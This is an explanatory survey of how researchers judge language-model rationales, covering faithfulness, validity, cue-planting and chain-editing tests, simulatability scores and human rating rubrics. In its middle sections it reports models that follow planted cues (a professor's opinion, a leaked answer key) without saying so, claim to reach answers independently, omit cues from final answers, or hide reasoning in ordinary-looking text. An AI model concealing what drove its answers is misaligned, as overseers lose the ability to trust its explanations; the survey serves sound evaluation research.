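# Judging model-written rationales: faithfulness, validity, pairwise human verdicts and the number of raters

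## Rationales, and the difference between faithful, valid and convincing

A language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a large body of writing. A rationale is text that the model writes to justify an answer. For example, if a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, the model may reply "No, because 7 × 13 = 91", where everything after "because" is the rationale. A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer, valid if it supports the answer, and convincing if it persuades the reader. Many studies ask people to read two rationales for the same question and say which is better. It is hard to tell what their choices measure without distinguishing these three properties.

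Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the material a judge works with into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is everything the model received, including any documents a search system fetched. The trace is the rationale, which they assume comes before the answer. *FRAME* (2022), a paper on metrics for rationales, contrasts free-text rationales with extractive ones, which only score words of the input. A free-text rationale can have any content, style and length, and it can include facts from outside the question, which may be wrong.

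### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected two rationales from the same model for every question. For one, they added the instruction "Let's think step by step", so the model wrote out its steps before answering, which is called a chain of thought. For the other, they asked the model to justify an answer it had already given, without changing it.

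The order matters because each piece of text a model produces can depend only on what came before. Write *x* for the question, *t* for a chain of thought and *y* for the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, gives the usual factorisation:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model draws the chain first and then draws an answer, given the question and the chain together. For a rationale *r* that follows the answer, the same rule of probability gives

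p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

and *r* does not appear in the term for the answer. It came too late to affect it.

A chain of thought can at least be faithful, but the term p(y | x, t) contains the question as well as the chain, so an ordinary chat model can take its answer straight from the question without using the chain. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, describe a design that prevents this, in which one component turns the question into a rationale and another must answer from the rationale alone. They regard such pipelines as faithful by construction, though weaker at the task.

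Whether a rationale comes before or after the answer therefore proves little about its faithfulness. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use "post-hoc reasoning" for a chain that a model writes before its answer but when that answer is already fixed. (Hong and Roth use "post-hoc" for text that comes after the answer.) Cox and colleagues also give a reason to expect such chains. If a model is given a chain containing a mistake, on a question so easy that it needs no working, it can follow the mistake to a wrong answer or disregard the chain and answer correctly. Users would presumably prefer the correct answer, but the model would be reasoning unfaithfully if it gave that answer.

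### Who relies on rationales

Readers want different things from rationales. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) mentions clinicians and patients, as well as developers, regulators and affected people who may need to understand or contest an automated decision. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds debugging, education and agents that operate software tools, where one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) also includes automated judges that rank or filter rationales for use in training, where an undetected flaw can pass into the next system.

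A student learning from a worked solution needs its steps to be correct, but how the model found them doesn't matter to her. In court, the model's actual reasoning does matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction may be the worst outcome of all.

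Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that decision-makers weigh rationales as arguments rather than treat them as reports on the model, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful rationale. These positions seem to conflict. The first seems right for a doctor who can check the evidence for a diagnosis herself. An auditor needs to know what the decision was based on, so the second position fits that case.

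### Four rationales for one answer

Faithfulness is how closely a rationale reflects the process that produced the model's answer. This is essentially Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's computation, so it loses information and will differ from the computation on some inputs. No method would meet a strict standard of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

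Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or valid. It varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

A rationale is valid when its claims are true and its steps lead to the answer given. Cox and colleagues sort chains of thought by the same two tests, whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. "91 is odd, so it is not prime" has a true premise, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Lee and Hockenmaier use "validity" only for the inference and call agreement with the facts in the query "groundedness". Under the wider definition, a valid rationale whose steps are strict deductions cannot end in a wrong answer, though an invalid one can easily end in a right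 one.

A rationale can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose, for example, that we could watch the computation behind a model's answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" In each case below, the model correctly answers "No".

| Case | What produced the answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and valid | A search for divisors, which found 7 | "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime." |
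| Faithful but invalid | A false rule about last digits | "No number ending in 1 is prime. 91 ends in 1, so it is not prime." |
| Valid but unfaithful | A run of sample questions in the prompt, all with the answer "No" | "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime." |
| Convincing but neither | The same run of "No" answers | "If 91 were prime, dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 27, so 91 is not prime." |

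The rule about last digits is false, since 11 and 31 are prime. The rationale would mislead a student, but it is close to ideal for an engineer looking for the fault in the model.

The argument from remainders uses a real theorem, Fermat's little theorem, but gets the arithmetic wrong. 3⁶ is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, and so does 3⁹⁰, which is (3⁶)¹⁵. The number 91 is the smallest composite that passes this test. A reader who knows a little mathematics is likely to be impressed by the theorem and the exact figure, while a number theorist may catch the error at once.

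The rationale about 7 × 13 appears twice, word for word, but is faithful in only one case. Even an expert could not tell the two apart by reading them, because they differ only in where the text came from. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. This argument is strong for faithfulness, but it does not cover everything a human reader does, since a rater who multiplies 7 by 13 is checking the claim instead of relying on how it sounds.

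An explanation can help people make better decisions even when it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of the input as its explanation. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Researchers who want to measure faithfulness therefore need a different test, such as altering a step of the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

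### One word, several meanings

In work on retrieval, where a model answers from documents that a search system has fetched, "faithful" usually means faithful to the documents rather than to the model. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, count an answer as faithful if its claims follow from the retrieved text, and score it by the share of claims that do. They split the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three claims, about the city, the country and the year. If the retrieved passage supports only the year, the score is 1/3, regardless of how the model came up with the claims.

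*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls the two senses "process faithfulness", a match with the model's internal reasoning, and "context faithfulness", support from the source text. A step can have either without the other, or have both and still be invalid. For example, if a retrieved web page had contained the false rule about numbers ending in 1, the rationale built on that rule would be faithful to both the page and the model's reasoning.

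In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" in another sense. They split it into "causality", meaning that each step follows logically from the steps before it, and "coverage", meaning that no essential step is missing. These criteria test validity and completeness, not what caused the answer. The rationale about 7 × 13 would pass both tests even if a run of "No" answers in the prompt had produced the model's reply. Mittal and Arike do say that the closest earlier benchmark instead uses "faithfulness" to mean alignment with internal computation.

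*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve attributes of rationales and defines faithfulness as support from "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". This definition makes human studies especially hard to interpret, because it combines two properties that can conflict. Human annotators cannot see the computation, so in practice their faithfulness scores measure only how well a rationale agrees with the evidence text.

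Even writers who use "faithful" to mean true to the model's own process disagree about how much a faithful rationale must contain. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires it to mention the factors that caused the decision. Suppose a model found the factor 7 and was also swayed by the run of "No" answers, but wrote only "7 × 13 = 91". Under this definition, the omission counts against the rationale. According to Nwadike and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava object that a text can play a real part in producing the answer without naming every cause. Both positions are reasonable, and a study that reports a rate of unfaithfulness should state which standard it applied.

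Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" in their field most commonly means consistency with the query and the previous steps, so a reader cannot assume that a paper uses the word in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The safest course is to ignore the label and check what the raters saw.

### The parts of a human study

The items in a human study are the questions or tasks on which people judge the rationales, and how the researchers picked them limits what the result can show. Pham and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they built their test set from rationales on which automated judges had disagreed. The share of faulty steps in such a set does not estimate the share in a model's everyday output.

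Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from two models with explanations written by people, and the paper's first three authors rated them. Authors know the task well, but they also know what they hope to find. Pham and colleagues recruited four annotators with bachelor's degrees and some knowledge of the field, and trained them on the list of error types. The annotators worked in pairs, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

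The instructions determine what raters measure, sometimes more than the researchers intend. In the study by Hong and Roth, participants saw a yes/no question and the answer of a "robot", actually a language model. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer to a follow-up question, not to give their own opinion. If the instructions had asked which explanation was more helpful, the same people reading the same explanations would have produced data about their preferences instead of how well they could predict the model's answers.

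A rater may score a single rationale, or compare two rationales for the same item and record a win, a tie or a loss for a named system. Kunz and colleagues had raters judge each text on its own by answering five yes/no questions, including whether it supported the answer, whether its content was factually correct and whether it gave a valid path of reasoning. With 200 items, three sources of explanations and three raters, this produced 9,000 answers for each of their two datasets. The retrieval dataset WikiEval, which Ispas and colleagues use, is based on comparisons. A model answered questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, once with the relevant text and once without, and two annotators decided which answer was more faithful to the text.

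Raters don't need a common scale to compare two rationales. A strict rater and a lenient one may give a rationale very different marks and still agree that it is better than its rival. But their verdict doesn't show how good either rationale is. If raters compare the false rule about last digits with the false remainder, one may well win, though neither is any good. Li and colleagues object that a bare win or loss also hides what made one rationale better, so they score attributes separately.

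Finer scores would not help raters judge faithfulness, though. If one model searched for divisors and another continued a pattern, but both wrote "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime", the only sensible verdict for a rater comparing the two rationales is a tie.

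## Testing whether a rationale reflects how the answer was reached

A rater who reads "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" cannot tell whether the model searched for divisors or continued a run of "No" answers from the sample questions in the prompt. Deleting those questions might change the answer if the model was following the pattern, but should not if it had searched for divisors. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by altering the prompt, the rationale or the question and checking whether the answer changes.

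Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, put the problem in formal terms. They compare the earlier steps that a later step logically needs with the earlier steps that in fact influence it. Suppose step 5 of a chain of thought follows from step 4 alone, but the model would have written a different step 5 if step 2 had been different. A reader sees a sound inference from step 4 and misses the influence of step 2. Write *q* for the question, *Aᵢ* for a step and σ(*Aᵢ*) for a minimal set of earlier steps that justifies it. Liu and colleagues count this quantity as unfaithful:

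I(Aᵢ ; earlier steps outside σ(Aᵢ) | q, σ(Aᵢ))

It measures how much information the other earlier steps add about *Aᵢ* once the question and the justifying steps are known. It is zero when the model relies only on the steps that support the inference. In the experiments, unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was correct, so checking the answer does not show whether the rationale is faithful either. The measure requires the model's probabilities for each step and a lot of computation. Simpler tests need only the model's answers.

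### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran some of the best-known early tests, using Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they truncated chains of thought, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. Each test starts with a chain and an answer that the model has already produced.

Researchers can truncate a reasoning chain after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, each time making the model answer from what is left. If the answer is the same at every cut, the model did not need the text after the first sentence to reach it. That text may still be a fair account of the model's reasoning, because the model may have carried out the missing steps internally.

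Researchers can also insert a mistake into the chain and let the model continue from there. Suppose a model writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 × 2 = 14", and a researcher changes the first sum to "3 + 4 = 8" and removes everything after it. A model that relies on the chain should now answer 16. If it still answers 14, it has disregarded the altered step. If it answers 15, the edit affected the answer, but not in the way the altered step implies. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, built arithmetic tasks for which a program calculates the answer that should follow an edit, so they could check for that answer instead of any change. They also found that scoring only correctly answered items raised one model's rate by 7.4 percentage points. A mistake test can be unfair to a model that spots the error. If the model writes "wait, 3 +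 4 is 7" and answers 14, the unchanged answer suggests that it ignored the chain, even though the chain explains the answer.

A paraphrase test rewords the chain of thought but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, the original wording probably carried information that a reader would not notice. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid reasoning steps inside ordinary-looking text. But a model that ignores its chain of thought will always pass, so the test means little without one of the others.

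Young reports that in the 2023 experiments the chain's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the variation persists. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 newer models and recorded how often the answer changed ("necessity"). They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it recovered the answer ("sufficiency"). When OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether a film review was positive, necessity was 88.3% and sufficiency 1.6%. For GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, they were 0.1% and 98.2%. Basu and Chakraborty call chains like GPT-5.4's decorative.

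That label may be too strong. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its steps, so it needed the chain. Yet deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers, and a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 90.9% of the time. One sentence should not help that much unless the model did further work that the test did not capture. If so, low necessity partly reflects how easily the model can rebuild what is missing.

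Necessity also depends on how redundant the evidence is. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews to test this. With a single clue to the reviewer's opinion, necessity was 3% for Claude Opus and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it rose to 35% and 28%. When several sentences support the same answer, removing any one of them still leaves good grounds for it, so a low score on such items is weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

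### Planting a cue

Another approach changes the prompt instead of the chain. Researchers add a cue that favours a particular answer, find the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether its chain mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues influenced models without appearing in their chains. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six types of cue on two reasoning models (models trained to write long chains before answering). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

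Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then again with each of six cues, for 41,832 runs in all. Every cue pointed to a wrong option, and a case counted as influenced only if the model changed its answer to that option. Five of the six cues were text, and they produced 10,276 influenced cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the chains of thought whether the model had acknowledged the cue.

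| Cue | What the prompt tells the model | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
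| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure, but this does not show that the model became more faithful. Young's cues were more explicit than the earlier ones, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

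The results also depended on which part of the output Young examined. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers may omit the cue simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, raters who see only the final answer could conclude that a model never acknowledges a cue that it discusses in its trace.

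Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models information about a person's preferences, whereas the cue in Young's study named an option outright. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails. They tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 samples with a cue and 100 without.

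Gema and colleagues set a higher bar than a mention, since a model can name a preference in passing without ever stating that it will act on it. They define the verbalized commitment rate (VCR) as the share of cue-following answers for which the model states in its chain that it is tailoring the answer to the preference. The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of all eligible answers that match the preference. The share of answers that follow the cue without any such statement is then

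UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

where UAR stands for unverbalized adoption rate. If half the answers follow the cue and the model states its decision in 60% of those cases, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models had a lower VCR when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool returns ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A test that places cues only in the user's message would therefore overstate how faithful most of these models are when they work with tools.

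Some of the cue-following answers may have matched the cue by coincidence, though, in which case the model had no influence to report. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model already took a firm position without the cue. But every scenario appears with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would still match it about half the time. CFR was between 0.43 and 0.58 across the four conditions.

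Cue tests also cover only the influence that researchers planted, so a model can pass by mentioning the professor even if it misdescribes everything else. A model that resists the cue produces no cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this problem to grow as models improve and fewer of them fall for cues. Young's open-weight models still switched to the cued answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

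### How the classifier changes the measured rate

Someone, or some program, has to read thousands of chains and decide whether the model acknowledged the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
- A pipeline counted every keyword match as faithful and sent the remaining chains to three language models, which decided by majority. Its rate was 82.6%.
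- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain and had to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer. This gave the 69.7% reported in *Lie to Me*.

The pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most about the professor cue, where the pipeline classed 97.3% of chains as faithful and Sonnet 4 classed 53.9% as faithful. Of the 2,034 chains, 883 were classed as faithful only by the pipeline and two only by Sonnet 4. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. For the grader cue, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% and 77.7%.

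In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search finds the mention of the professor and classes the chain as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classes it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one used by Claude Sonnet 4 seems better for a test of faithfulness. The model switched to B only when the prompt included the professor's suggestion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

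Young's keyword results call for caution because the rates for the five cues, weighted by the number of cases, average about 82%, but the overall rate is given as 74.4%. The figures for the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent, so the comparison between those two is safer.

The choice of classifier can change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts. When Gema and colleagues used a second judge, it gave higher VCR estimates for every model and changed some rankings, but reproduced their main findings. A large difference between two conditions may well remain under a different judge even if a model's exact score changes.

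No human labelled Young's chains, so the three rates cannot be checked against human labels. Human raters would face the same ambiguity if the instructions asked only whether a rationale "acknowledges" the cue. Some would look for a mention, and others for an admission that the cue affected the answer.

### Predicting the model's answer

People can play a more direct part in a test of simulatability, which measures how well a rater can predict what a model will answer. The rater makes one prediction without the rationale and another with it. The raw score is the improvement in accuracy:

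gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The rater does not have to judge whether the rationale is faithful or convincing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) favour this approach in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* because comparing a model's explanation with a human one shows only whether the explanation resembles what a person would write.

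If the rater predicts the answer to the same question that the rationale explains, the raw score can be high because the rationale gives the answer away. A rater who reads a rationale ending "so 91 is not prime" will correctly predict "No" without learning anything about how the model works. "The answer is no because it is no" would earn the same score. Hase and colleagues call this leakage.

Their adjustment adds a third prediction, which the rater makes from the rationale alone, without the question. For item *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the rater predicts correctly from the question and rationale together, and 0 otherwise. Define *bᵢ* in the same way for the question alone, and *kᵢ* for the rationale alone. A rationale leaks if *kᵢ* = 1. The leakage-adjusted score averages the gain within each group and gives the groups equal weight:

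LAS = ½ × [mean of (aᵢ − bᵢ) where kᵢ = 1 + mean of (aᵢ − bᵢ) where kᵢ = 0]

Suppose that a rater judges 100 items and 80 of the rationales leak.

| Rationales | Items | Correct without rationale | Correct with rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 91 | 0.31 |

The raw gain is 0.31, but the adjusted score is only ½ × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.175. Even that is too high, because all of the benefit comes from rationales that give away the answer, and the others made the rater slightly worse. The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it, so the two groups are worth reporting separately. Some rationales will also be sorted into the wrong group. On yes/no questions, a rater who guesses from an uninformative rationale will be right about half the time, and whenever the guess is right, the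 rationale will count as leaking.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Researchers can avoid most of this leakage by having readers predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced such a test for language models, called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well. The explanation is precise if such predictions match the model's real answers, and general if it supports predictions about many different inputs. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the method treats the input as unsimulatable instead of forcing a guess.

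*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a version with two phases. Write *x* for the original question, *y* for the model's answer to it, *e* for the explanation and *x′* for the altered question. The predictor *P* makes two predictions:

without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The original answer *y* is available both times, so an explanation earns nothing by repeating it.

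This test can separate rationales about 91 that reflect how the model reached its answer from those that don't. Suppose the altered question is "Is 11 a prime number?" A model that uses the rule that no number ending in 1 is prime will answer "No", and a rater who has read that rule can predict this. A rater who has read "7 × 13 = 91" will probably predict "Yes", which is correct if the model searches for divisors but wrong if it continues a run of "No" answers. The gain may not show this difference, though, because most people would have predicted "Yes" for 11 without the rationale. Reading it then doesn't change the rater's accuracy for either model.

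Mayne and colleagues developed a 2026 successor, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations corrected a net 30% of the errors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with five language models as the predictors. In one dataset, the model is asked whether a patient has heart disease, and the altered question describes a real patient who differs in at most two features. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the raw gain in accuracy from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

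A further experiment complicates these encouraging results. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one that a different model had written after giving the same answer. NSG fell only from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. They stress that models explain themselves better than other models can, and the advantage did appear in all five model families. But the replacement explanations still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the original score, even though another model cannot report on the original model's process. Much of NSG therefore seems to reflect general knowledge of how a capable model would treat such a case.

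Explanations can also fail seriously even when they do well on average. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

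*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less favourable results than Mayne and colleagues, and suggests that the different tasks may account for the contrast. Explanations from two Qwen models with no extra training in explaining themselves did not help any of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After such training, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the Qwen models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

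All of these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably, so the gain may be noise. With explanations, accuracy was 6 points higher on questions with added background facts but 2 points lower on questions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.

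The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Some people who had correctly predicted the model's next answer without an explanation changed their minds after reading one, because it contained a plausible but irrelevant detail.

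## Judging whether a rationale supports its answer

The details that misled some people in Hong and Roth's study were plausible but irrelevant, so it would not have helped to check whether they were true. A rater also has to ask what a claim does for the answer. Validity, which requires true claims and steps that lead to the answer, can be split into four questions:

- Are the claims true?
- Does each step follow from what came before?
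- Is a needed step missing?
- Does the whole support this answer and not another?

In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) give the example of a model asked whether US Supreme Court justices have longer terms than most senators. It wrote that justices serve for nine months, that this is longer than a senator's six years, and that the answer is therefore yes. The answer is right because justices serve for life, but the rationale gets both their term and the comparison wrong.

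Missing steps are harder to judge because every rationale leaves something out. "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" omits the definition of a prime number, which few readers will mind. But a model can also omit the difficult part. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that OpenAI's o3-mini frequently skipped essential proof steps by calling them "trivial".

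Researchers disagree about which omissions count as flaws. The audit instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) count any skipped intermediate step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in models' physics solutions but did not mark a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete. The proof judge in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) accepts minor local defects but fails a proof with a missing case or a gap on which the argument depends. This last rule seems best for judging support, though a rater needs to know the subject well to tell which gaps are harmless.

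A rater who knows the answer is correct may also fill in a gap in the rationale without noticing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who reached the correct area but left out required work, such as solving for the side lengths and rejecting an invalid condition. A Gemini model inferred the missing algebra from the correct result and gave full marks, while the human grader assessed only what the student had written.

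The reasoning in a rationale can support one answer while the rationale ends with another. In a science question quoted by Kawabata and Sugawara, farmers hunt the local hawks until none are left, and the correct option is that mice and rats will multiply. The model mentions this in passing but concludes that the chickens will have less disease, which is a different option, and then gives the correct letter anyway. A rater can catch this by covering the last line and working out which option the steps lead to.

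### A rubric with two questions

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked people to score rationales for StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several facts. Raters saw the question, an answer and a rationale, then answered "Does the Explanation justify the given Answer to the Question?" If they said yes, they also judged how much information the rationale added "beyond just reiterating what is stated in Question and Answer". Together the two replies give a score from −1 to 3.

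| Does it justify the answer? | Additional information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | −1 |
| Yes | None | 0 |
| Yes | Little | 1 |
| Yes | Some | 2 |
| Yes | Sufficient | 3 |

Three people scored each rationale, and Jiang and colleagues took the mean. With 229 questions and four models, there were 2,748 individual scores. The average was 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for Llama2-7B and 0.39 for Flan-T5 Large.

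The mean can hide a serious disagreement. Scores of 3, 1 and −1 have the same mean as three scores of 1, but the −1 means that one rater thought the rationale did not support the answer at all. Reporting the share of "no" replies alongside the mean would be useful.

The rubric also doesn't assess whether a rationale's claims are true. Jiang and colleagues warned raters that the given answer might be wrong but told them to ignore this, and did not want them to judge facts from their own knowledge. Raters also had little time to look anything up. They earned $0.05 per rationale, or about $10 an hour, which works out at 18 seconds per rationale. A high score therefore means roughly that the rationale would support the answer if its claims were true.

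Judging whether a rationale supports its answer is hard without knowing some facts. One of the StrategyQA questions is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers, a Los Angeles baseball team, to the White Sox of Chicago. A sample rationale for "yes" gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, when it is actually over 20,000 km. The two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so if the rationale's figure were true, the wall would fall short and the answer would be "no". A rater who did not know the distance could easily miss this.

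### Rationales that only restate the answer

"91 is not prime because it is not a prime number" uses its conclusion as its premise, although it contains no false claim and the conclusion follows. *RefGrader* (2025), which adapts Olympiad marking to automatic graders, lists such circular reasoning as a fallacy. In the rubric of Jiang and colleagues, a paraphrase of the answer counts as supporting it but adds nothing, so it scores 0, while an irrelevant rationale scores −1.

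People write empty rationales too. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that 88% of the rationales in the development set of CoS-E, which crowdworkers wrote for commonsense questions, added no background knowledge. In a test on 100 questions, raters saw a CoS-E rationale and a sentence that only combined the question and the answer. They chose which one they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge, or answered "neither". For 92% of the questions, the majority chose neither. When the rationales came from ECQA, a more carefully written collection, the majority preferred the rationale for 73% of the questions and the combined sentence for 9%. Without the "neither" option, the CoS-E comparison would have produced many winners that most raters did not find useful.

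Researchers can also remove empty rationales before a comparison starts. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had models pick the better of two arguments and explain the choice. Three crowdworkers then answered yes/no questions about each rationale, including whether it merely repeated the argument, and the majority decided. This screening cut a sample of 360 pairs to 204. Elaraby and colleagues also checked "validity", by which they meant only that a rationale was grammatical and coherent.

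Empty rationales are a bigger problem for automatic measures that reward leakage, and the adjustment by Hase and colleagues is undefined when every rationale gives the answer away. Jiang and colleagues instead train a predictor to ignore the words that leak the answer:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words that most affect its predictions across the dataset are suspected leaks.
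2. Another model rewrites the suspected words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" might also appear as "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same.
3. A predictor trains on all these versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only clues that work equally well in each. The words "True" and "False" no longer help, because they now point to the wrong answer as often as to the right one.
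4. A separate predictor trains without any rationales, as a baseline.

Write *x* for the question, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the correct answer. The score is then

RORA = mean of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)]

where the first probability comes from the predictor in step 3 and the second from the baseline. On a yes/no question, a rationale that moves the predictor from 0.5 to certainty scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

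Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on rationales that they had made empty on purpose.

| Rationale | RORA | Without the correction for leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The same facts, followed by the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
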